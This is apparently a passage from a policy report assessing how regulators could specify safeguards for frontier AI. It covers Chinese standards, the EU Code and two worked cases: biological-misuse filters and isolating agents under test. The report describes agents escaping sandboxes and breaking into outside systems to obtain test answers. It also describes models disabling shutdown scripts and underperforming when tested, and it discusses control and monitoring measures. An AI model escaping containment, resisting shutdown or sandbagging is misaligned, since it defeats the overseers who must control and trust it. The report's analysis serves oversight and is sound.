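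The International AI Safety Report also does not estimate what any safeguard costs, though it mentions that filters use extra computing power and that human approval is impractical for a chat service with millions of users. A regulator writing a code would have to get cost estimates from developers and check them.

### Keeping up

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Its chart of prompt-injection results stops at models released in August 2025, so by December 2026 even the newest of those models was more than a year old. Its table of jailbreaks, which includes harmful requests in Morse code or Swahili, was already dated at publication, because many leading models could by then resist most of these techniques.

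The sandboxing entry in the summary of safeguards is a more serious example. It lists only one drawback, that an isolated agent cannot do some useful tasks, and does not mention that an agent might escape. In July 2026, five months after publication, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up with 40 experts, also published a brief on the break-in on 21 September, within about two months of it. Bengio co-chairs the panel, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

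Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports the panel's view that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. If so, a properly built sandbox may still work. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel released the brief unedited so that world leaders could have it in time for a meeting, which suggests that a faster schedule can leave less time for editing.

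The EU Code uses "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology. Even half-yearly updates could not establish what that is, because a technique could reach the forefront the week after an edition closed. An old edition can still set a lower limit. A developer could hardly claim in December 2026 not to have known about a weakness that its own reviewers had seen in print in February.

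A code could rely on some findings for years, such as that nobody can recall a model's weights after publishing them, and that a red team finding nothing does not show a model is safe. Success rates for particular attacks go out of date sooner and need frequent testing.

### Evidence for a code

The Safety Report has almost no legal authority. Its disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, and a developer that ignores it faces no penalty. It is a survey that avoids recommendations, so it is hardly the kind of government guidance that HSE may recognise. It is more specific than most of the candidates about techniques and their weaknesses, but it contains no performance levels.

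The International AI Safety Report is strongest on independence. Companies could comment on the draft but could not block a finding, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Although the panel is international, the British government commissioned the work and the secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The writers also depend on what companies choose to disclose about their safeguards, which varies widely.

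Some contributors to the Safety Report also worked on other candidates. Marietje Schaake, another chair of the EU Code's drafting, is a senior adviser to the report, and Jessica Newman, an author of the Berkeley profile, is one of its writers. A regulator that finds the same idea in all three documents should not count it as three independent endorsements.

The Safety Report's low authority may help protect this independence. If each entry became a legal duty, the companies that review the draft would have a strong reason to dispute words like "effective", and governments might treat their nominees as negotiators. A regulator would do better to cite the report as evidence in a consultation on a code and take responsibility for the requirements itself.

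Developers could cite the same evidence in their defence. The International AI Safety Report says that for technical safeguards "best practices are not yet established", and a company's lawyers would certainly quote this to a regulator that tried to enforce a particular practice. Under HSE's approach this would be a weak defence, because the duty is just as strict where no good practice exists.

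## Chinese frameworks, standards and company commitments

The American, British and European documents on frontier AI let each developer decide how well its safeguards must work. A Chinese standard sets pass marks for public chatbots' answers, and officials review services before release, but the standard's tests mostly cover political and social content. Chinese texts on weapons and loss of control are mostly voluntary and contain few numbers.

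### From binding rules to proposals

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues the main binding rules on AI, sometimes jointly with other ministries. National standards rank below these rules. Some are mandatory, but most are only recommended. A committee called TC260 drafts the standards on cybersecurity and AI security, and also publishes non-binding framework documents.

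| Type of document | Issuer | Example | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | CAC, alone or with other ministries | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Penalties, or an order to suspend the service |
| Mandatory national standards | The state standards authorities | A standard for AI agents, still in draft | A breach of the law, once in force |
| Recommended national standards | The same authorities | Security requirements for generative AI services | No direct penalty, but officials may not accept the service |
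| Framework documents | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | No penalty |
| Company pledges | AI Industry Alliance of China | AI Safety Commitments | No penalty |
| Institutes' proposals | Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | No penalty |

China has nearly 200 key AI standards, according to an industry ministry official cited in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This count covers the whole sector and does not show how many standards concern severe risks. China has no general AI law. *AI Safety in China #23*, by Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, explains that the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements.

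### Pass marks for a chatbot's answers

Under the 2023 interim measures, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to CAC's provincial office. Provincial and national officials then review the application and can test the model themselves. In practice, a company needs official acceptance of its filing before it launches.

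TC260 supplied the figures in a technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a recommended national standard. The 2024 text lists 31 risks and includes these pass marks:

- Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank that covers all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
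- It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.

The two refusal thresholds limit both failures to refuse dangerous requests and needless refusals, a trade-off that the Frontier Model Forum leaves to each developer. The overall arrangement is also closer to HSE's than anything in Europe or America. The binding rules set a general duty, a lower-level document contains the figures so that officials can revise them separately, and a regulator can keep a service off the market.

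The 31 risks include content that breaches "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice. For catastrophic risks, TC260 set no pass mark and only asked providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or for biological and chemical weapons.

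A regulator could not simply extend the existing marks to weapons. The nerve-agent filter that skilled testers beat once in 200 attempts would pass the 95% test easily, yet a filter that only just passed would let through one request in 20. If attempts were independent, an attacker would then have a better than even chance of success after 14 of them:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

A sample of prepared questions is also an easier opponent than a red team that adapts to each refusal.

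CAC can set numerical requirements for content partly because it regards a forbidden answer as the harm itself. Counting forbidden answers therefore measures the harm directly, and the state decides which answers are forbidden. With a biological weapon, the harm depends on how much the model helped and what the user does afterwards, so a count of refusals is only a proxy. The Chinese example shows that a regulator can impose sample sizes and pass marks on developers of large models, but it does not show how to choose the right test for rare disasters.

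The rules also leave a gap before release. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A company could therefore test a dangerous agent internally without filing anything. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 happened during testing.

Other official testing has similar priorities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (made-up answers). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs its own safety assessments. Companies register for these by invitation (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a developer that expects a poor result can decline.

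### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's best-known text on wider risks has had three versions. The first was released on 9 September 2024 to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies, researchers and others, according to SESEC's English copy, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

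In the first version, TC260 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed training data, and those that arise from its use. Version 2.0 added a third group for wider effects on society, including employment and ethics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, said the risks covered had evolved significantly in version 2.0 and included the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also said version 2.0 had more sophisticated safeguards and a scheme for grading risks.

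In 2024, before version 2.0, TC260 warned that AI could help people without expertise design or obtain weapons. It also told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets. This addresses the hazard at its source, but TC260 did not specify how thoroughly developers must screen the data or how anyone should check the screening.

#### Loss of control

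Official thinking on loss of control has changed quickly across the three versions. In 1.0, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In 2.0, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

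TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a special box on reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of an isolated environment into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The framework names no company, but the last case fits the break-in at Hugging Face. It also warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and calls for researchers to work on agreed principles for catastrophic risks.

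TC260 also notes that outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, and that users can remove those of open models.

#### Grades and measures

TC260 grades risk by an AI system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, then matches measures to the grade. The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (OhmyNews) reports that version 3.0 has five grades. By contrast, American developers' frameworks mostly depend on what a model could help an attacker do. A modest system that controls a power grid could get a high grade in China but fall below every threshold in an American company's policy.

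The most concrete part of 3.0 is an appendix on AI agents. According to OhmyNews's summary, the operator gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and requires human approval for high-risk actions. When it retires an agent, the operator withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. An inspector could check all of these measures from access records, and most would be as useful in the UK as in China.

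In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, says that regular professional testing of guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden flaws in open-source components is still missing. Another official describes the intended system as self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. That combination would be stronger than the EU Code's reliance on developers' own reports if regulators published the results of the spot checks.

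### A mandatory standard for agents

In May 2026 three Chinese regulators issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard's version of the Straits Times article reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour. That wording does not specify how fast a developer must block an agent, so what developers must do in practice depends largely on the standards that follow.

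CAC has proposed a mandatory national standard for agent applications. According to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), the draft covers identity, system permissions, tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, logs, monitoring and emergency shutdown. It would apply to agents on people's devices and in the cloud, from design to maintenance. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told reporters it would be the world's first mandatory standard of its kind.

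Some participants objected that the term "intelligent agent" was still unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hinder innovation. The first objection matters most to an inspector, because HSE recognises only practices with a clearly defined scope. In July, TC260 also published draft requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) says the mandatory standard would extend Chinese governance from content and training data to systems that act on their own.

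If China adopts the standard, its requirements for logs and emergency shutdown would carry more legal force than the ten practices on agent incidents that American agencies published in October. But the standard would apply to applications, so it might not cover a developer testing an unreleased model.

### What Chinese companies promised

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body linked to CAICT, organised a set of AI Safety Commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) puts the number of companies at 17. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises the promises:

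- set up teams to manage safety and risk
- test models rigorously
- protect data and secure infrastructure
- be more transparent
- carry out safety research

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the commitments closely mirror those made at the AI Seoul Summit. Zhipu (now Z.AI) had signed the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025. However, AGORA's summary of the Chinese commitments includes neither element of the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to set a threshold at which risk becomes intolerable and to hold back a model that reaches it.

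CAICT presented an expanded text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with new passages on international cooperation and frontier risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a call to assess abuse in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk scenarios, and says this may refer to catastrophic misuse. The wording is general enough that a company could apply it to financial fraud and ignore biological risks.

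Several companies, including DeepSeek, reportedly disclosed that month how they had carried out the original commitments. It is less clear who has signed the expanded text. CAICT planned to follow up through further disclosure and testing, which would make the pledges easier to judge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which CAICT singles out "frontier risks", such as models that resist alignment, and suggests setting governance priorities by three variables, including the severity of harm.

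### Yellow lines and red lines

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory have gone furthest on catastrophic risk. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 has "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper from December 2024, had already set out the idea and presented it as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's.

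| Zone | Where the model stands | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Basic testing and routine precautions |
| Yellow | Past the early warning but short of the red line | Stronger safeguards, extra oversight and controlled deployment |
| Red | Past the limit of acceptable risk | Possible restrictions on further development or release |

One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. An inspector could measure a model's score precisely, but the red line is vague and, as with xAI's benchmarks, the link between score and harm is uncertain.

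*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the laboratory's tests of a range of models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Several reasoning models entered the yellow zone for self-replication and for strategic deception and scheming, and the researchers recommended closer monitoring and controlled deployment for these models. They could not require developers to do either, so the results are better evidence that outsiders can run such tests than that anyone acts on the findings.

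Results from mid-2025 are too old to describe current models. Concordia AI also runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitor, whose August 2026 update was headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold", according to the contents page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026). That threshold is not necessarily the framework's red line. The monitor's May report had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Also in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports, so Chinese models share the containment problem.

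*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's tests for frontier risks. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI staff published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The involvement of a developer, Z.AI, makes practical advice more likely, but it also gives a company that releases open-weight models a say in the standard for releasing them.

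### Could this count as international consensus?

Like NIST's guidance, Chinese national standards fall outside HSE's usual list of sources, but a British regulator could still cite them as evidence that a measure is feasible and widely accepted. The EU's AI Office has a further reason to look at them, because the Code defines best practice by what providers of models with systemic risk accept. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe is arguably one of those providers, even if it has not signed the Code.

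The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) is the best evidence of agreement across borders. Zeng Yi of the Beijing institute and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the programme behind it, and the contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent, the French safety group SaferAI and the British Standards Institution. For severe and irreversible risks, the report recommends dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over, roll back or shut down a system. The EU Code has similar requirements on testing and thresholds.

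The report does not represent the position of any of these institutions, so having a contributor from the British Standards Institution does not imply British endorsement. It also finds that practice lags behind principle. Of the 24 countries it assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. HSE recognises practices, whereas a regulator could point to agreement on what developers should do but not to a record of them doing it.

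Some of the agreement between Chinese and Western experts also comes from borrowing, since the Chinese commitments follow the Seoul text and the yellow lines build on Anthropic's policy. This weakens any claim that the two groups reached the same conclusions independently. However, HSE looks for acceptance by the people who must apply a practice and does not require independent discovery. Chinese companies have little reason to defer to Anthropic, so their adoption of thresholds would be good evidence that thresholds are practicable, but most have so far only made a pledge.

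#### Independence from the state and from companies

The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raises the harder objection, arguing that the Communist Party's political goals severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that much of what the state calls AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework gives this some support. It lists foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI, which looks more like a trade grievance than a finding about how models fail.

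State authorship alone does not disqualify a text, since HSE is also a state body. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted 3.0 with research institutes and companies under CAC's guidance. No developer could have blocked it, so in that respect TC260 is more independent of industry than the Frontier Model Forum. Tse also says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. A regulator can adopt a rule on agents' permissions without adopting one on political speech, because outsiders can examine each rule's purpose separately.

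Companies still have considerable influence over the details. TC260's new working group on AI security has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. China Mobile is leading the drafting of the mandatory agent standard. Foreign membership lets some outsiders object, although these members are companies too. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, so a regulator should not count TC260's standards and the laboratory's framework as fully separate endorsements.

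Outsiders can check little of this because CAC publishes the names of services that have completed filing, but not their test scores. A foreign regulator that wanted to rely on the Chinese pass marks would have to ask for those scores or test the same models with its own questions.

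## Two safeguards checked against every source

The candidates are easier to judge in use than in the abstract. HSE's five-step procedure suits frontier AI because HSE wrote it for high hazards that existing good practice does not fully cover. HSE tells the duty-holder to:

1. review its accident scenarios, and its arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them
2. identify the relevant good practice
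3. comply with that practice as far as it applies
4. ask whether any other measures would reduce the risk further
5. work out which of those are reasonably practicable, and adopt them

This section applies the procedure to two safeguards. The first combines filters with restricted access to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The second isolates AI agents so that they stay inside the test environment. No regulator has recognised any of the sources as good practice for either safeguard, so at step 2 an assessor would have to ask which sources could serve as good practice.

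### Help with biological weapons

Suppose a developer's model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer filters requests and answers on its ordinary service and offers vetted scientists a version with looser filters.

The scenarios at step 1 should include misuse of the scientists' version. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations had largely concentrated on standard releases and paid less consistent attention to such "trusted access" programmes. If 5,000 scientists have accounts, and each account has a one in 10,000 chance a year of falling into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is:

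1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Developers therefore need to monitor even well-vetted users. GovAI's earlier report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions for researchers.

At step 2, the assessor would find the following.

| Source | Names filters or restricted access? | Sets a performance level? | Requires an outside check? | Consequence of ignoring it |
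|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Yes, as examples | No, only "sufficiently robust" | Yes, with two exceptions | The company must show compliance with the AI Act another way, and risks a fine if it cannot |
| UK catalogue of 2023 | Yes | No | Suggests one | None |
| AI Security Institute's principles | In general terms | No, the developer writes the requirement | Recommends one | None |
| NIST's draft on misuse | Yes | No | Recommends testers independent of the developer | None directly, though a court might treat it as evidence |
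| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Auditors check the management system | No certificate |
| RAND's security levels | No, they concern theft | Not for filters | Not for filters | None |
| Frontier Model Forum's reports | Yes, in detail | No | Optional | None |
| Partnership on AI and Berkeley guidance | Restricted access | No | Partnership on AI recommends one | None |
| Developers' frameworks | Usually | Only in words such as "adequate" | Varies | In California, up to $1 million for breaking a published framework |
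| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No, it makes no recommendations | None |
| Chinese rules on public chatbots | Refusals and blocked keywords | Yes, but mostly for political and social content | Officials review the service | The service cannot launch, or must suspend |
| Chinese frameworks on severe risks | Controlled deployment | For some model capabilities, not for filters | No | None |

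The Code comes closest to a complete row. It names the measures, requires outside evaluators and is backed by law, but it sets no performance level, and the result depends mainly on that gap. GovAI's October report is good evidence that the gap matters in practice. It concludes that existing requirements give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks and communicate them to the AI Office. As a result, companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, and officials cannot easily compare them. Officials also see little of how a company responds to worrying findings, before or after release.

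Two of GovAI's five priorities would fill much of the empty cell. Under them, companies would report how well their safeguards perform and resist attack, and would link each capability threshold to a named response. GovAI says some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code, so the Commission cannot assume that signatories will provide all this under the current Code.

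The Chinese rules on chatbots are the only source that sets a pass mark for refusals, at 95%. An assessor could use the procedure but not the pass mark, which was never meant to cover determined attackers.

The Code's requirement for an outside check is stronger than it looks, because outside evaluators must follow the same appendix as the company's own testers. The appendix, written by Samwald and colleagues, covers attacks on safeguards and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But the evaluators have no official standard for deciding whether a filter fails.

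#### Complying, and then doing more

At step 3, the developer could install filters, vet its scientists, hire outside evaluators and keep the records that NIST recommends. Another developer could take the same steps with much weaker filters, and the assessor would have no agreed basis for treating the two differently.

Step 4 is easier because the sources name many other measures the developer could take, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or adding another filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts such measures by function. The Forum makes no claim about which combination is best, because researchers are still studying how to measure resistance to new attacks.

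The assessor therefore has too little evidence at step 5. The developer can estimate what another filter would cost but not how many attacks it would prevent, so neither of them can show whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

Better reporting would help. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological evaluations, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard begins with tests of what a model can do, so someone would have to extend it to tests of filters.

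In August 2026, a working group on biological evaluations at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) set out what evaluators must report before anyone can compare their result with another. They should describe the model together with its prompts, settings, tools and safeguards, as well as the tasks, the testers' access and resources, the scoring and the baseline. A change in any of these can alter the score, so an assessor would learn very little from a bare statement that a filter stopped 99% of requests.

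Results also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a public tracker of how models handle biological questions. Scores change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. A model might therefore pass at release and fail a week later, or the reverse.

### AI agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. They also reached other companies' services, including the systems of a Modal Labs customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

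Similar incidents involved Anthropic's Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K3, so the problem was not confined to OpenAI. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report in which Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen warned that such incidents were likely to happen again.

An assessor reviewing scenarios at step 1 would ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the escape. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning about a breakaway hacking incident, after earlier tests showed that models could escape. If these reports are accurate, OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the escape was not reasonably foreseeable.

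#### What the sources said before July

| Source | On isolating agents before the incident | Since |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | One line on sandboxes, to stop a model copying itself out | Same text; the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |
| UK catalogue of 2023 | Internal use may need its own safeguards | Same text |
| AI Security Institute | Guidance on misuse; research sketches on controlling models | International standards promised for discussion |
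| NIST | A draft on deliberate misuse | Ten voluntary practices on agent incidents, written with two other agencies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | General risk management | No apparent change |
| RAND's security levels | Isolation to protect weights from theft | No apparent change |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sandboxes among other controls; a brief on agent security in June | No follow-up by the end of July |
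| Partnership on AI and Berkeley guidance | A Berkeley companion on agents in February | No apparent change |
| Developers' frameworks | Mostly about capability thresholds and release | OpenAI has tightened its research controls |
| International AI Safety Report | Sandboxing is effective but limits usefulness | A separate UN panel has published a brief on the break-in |
| Chinese texts | A May policy on agents slipping out of control; a draft mandatory standard for applications | A new framework describes escapes from tests |

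The Code's one line on sandboxing shows why so many documents gave so little protection. It lists "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation", and OpenAI did have a sandbox. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated", and it later added that the models had no direct internet access. A company could therefore have installed that measure and still suffered the escape. The harm also differed from the one the Code was written to address, because the agents attacked another company's systems.

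The Code's rules on testing make this omission more serious because they give evaluators the least protected version of a model. OpenAI ran its test in much the same way, without the filters it uses on its public services and with models less likely to refuse. This is sensible science, but safety then depends mostly on how well the test environment is isolated. The Code calls for appropriate security measures when evaluators get such access, but it mentions only risks to the model's own security.

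OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which predates the incident, has a similar limit. It covers externally released models and, only "in some cases", models used internally, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has published the most detailed revisions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI designed the network so that one compromised part does not by itself open a route to the internet, and it is continuously using its own models to attack the boundaries.

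OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September OpenAI added that it had clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, and that its Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

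These accounts describe what OpenAI has installed and intends. An assessor would still want someone outside the company to attack the new boundaries.

The changes are useful evidence at step 5 because OpenAI gives a cost. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. Suppose a developer spends £50 million a year on that computing, so that monitoring costs £10 million, and an escape would cause £100 million of damage. With a proportion factor of five, the developer would have to pay for the monitoring unless:

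£10 million > 5 × £100 million × *r*

Here *r* is the amount by which monitoring lowers the yearly chance of an escape. The developer could refuse only if *r* were below two percentage points, and after the escapes of 2026, few developers could confidently argue that it is.

HSE expects a new installation to start from current good practice, and an existing one to move towards it as far as is reasonably practicable, through partial measures if necessary. HSE would not require every developer to copy OpenAI, but OpenAI's approach fits this pattern. It paused risky work across its research clusters, then decided workload by workload what could resume. A significant number of workloads were still paused on 18 August.

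### What a sufficient specification would contain

Safety engineers in other industries would start earlier in a model's development than most of the documents in the two tables do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticises work on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on testing a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests confirm only part of that. An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), had proposed that developers use safety cases to explain how they followed their frameworks, and that regulators use them to assess compliance. The York researchers accept the general idea but want the argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model.

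Their account of ordinary practice implies that a specification for either safeguard should include:

- the system, and the setting in which people will use or test it
- the hazard, such as dangerous biological knowledge, and the event that would cause harm
- whether the developer can eliminate the hazard, and if not, how it will reduce the likelihood or severity of harm
- the reduction in risk that each safeguard must achieve
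- the evidence for that reduction, from development through to retirement
- the remaining risk, and the person who decides whether to accept it
- a log of known hazards, with someone responsible for acting on each

The required reduction in risk is the hardest part. Engineers usually derive it from an industry standard or regulation, and the York researchers count the lack of such "derived safety requirements" among the biggest obstacles for AI. The derivation itself is simple. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one biological attack enabled by a model every 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. If 20 serious attackers try the model each year, and one in 100 of those who get its full help goes on to carry out an attack, the share of attackers who may defeat the safeguards is:

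0.001 ÷ (20 × 0.01) = 0.005, or one in 200

If one in ten attackers who got full help succeeded, the limit would tighten to one in 2,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. GovAI lists a February 2026 study of how much models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology, but those models are now old, and completing a laboratory task falls far short of carrying out an attack.

Even a limit of one in 200 would be impractical to test directly. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attacker in 200 succeeds, a regulator would need 598 independent teams to try and all fail. The regulator would have to measure a proxy instead, as HSE does with water temperature.

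Extreme harms are a further problem. The York researchers observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it does so only if someone puts a finite value on the harm, because otherwise no safeguard could cost too much.

### Two illustrative clauses

Neither clause below comes from any source. They show how a regulator could combine the useful parts of several documents.

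> This illustrative clause applies to any model that the regulator has found can help a novice make a biological weapon. Before release, every three months afterwards, and after any significant change to the safeguards, an independent team of biologists and jailbreak specialists must attack each version the developer offers. The team must spend at least 160 hours on each version and, for versions reserved for vetted users, must also try to pass the vetting under false pretences. The developer may offer a version only if the team finds no general way to get help that the version should refuse. The developer must report the team's access and methods, and how often the filters blocked harmless questions.

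Nobody can yet justify the 160 hours. The figure is one person's work for the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, so it reflects how long testers need. No one can show that a safeguard that withstands 160 hours of testing prevents much more harm than one that withstands 40, or that 1,000 hours would be enough. The AI Security Institute's testers have broken recent models' safeguards within hours, so the clause might also keep every capable model off the market.

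> **Isolation of agents under test (illustration only).** This clause applies whenever a developer trains or tests an agent that can run code or use tools. The developer must place at least two independent barriers between the agent and every system outside the test, so that the failure of one does not let the agent out. Before the developer relies on the barriers, an independent team must attack them with the most capable agents available to it. The developer must monitor the whole test. If, within 30 minutes of an alert, staff cannot rule out an attempt to cross a barrier, they must stop the test. The developer must report any crossing or near miss to the regulator within five days.

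Two barriers are the fewest that leave one in place if the other fails, and five days matches the Code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Nobody can justify the 30 minutes, which OpenAI chose for itself. In that time, 1,000 agents working in parallel can do 500 hours of work, about as much as one person does in three months, and they may work much faster than a person. A regulator could defend a particular limit only if it knew how long capable agents need to get through the second barrier after defeating the first, and that time would change with each new model.

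The York researchers would probably object to such fixed figures. They criticise a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, arguing that a safety case should adapt to its context. A regulator could avoid this objection by following HSE's division between code and guidance, with the duties in an approved code and the 160 hours and 30 minutes in guidance.
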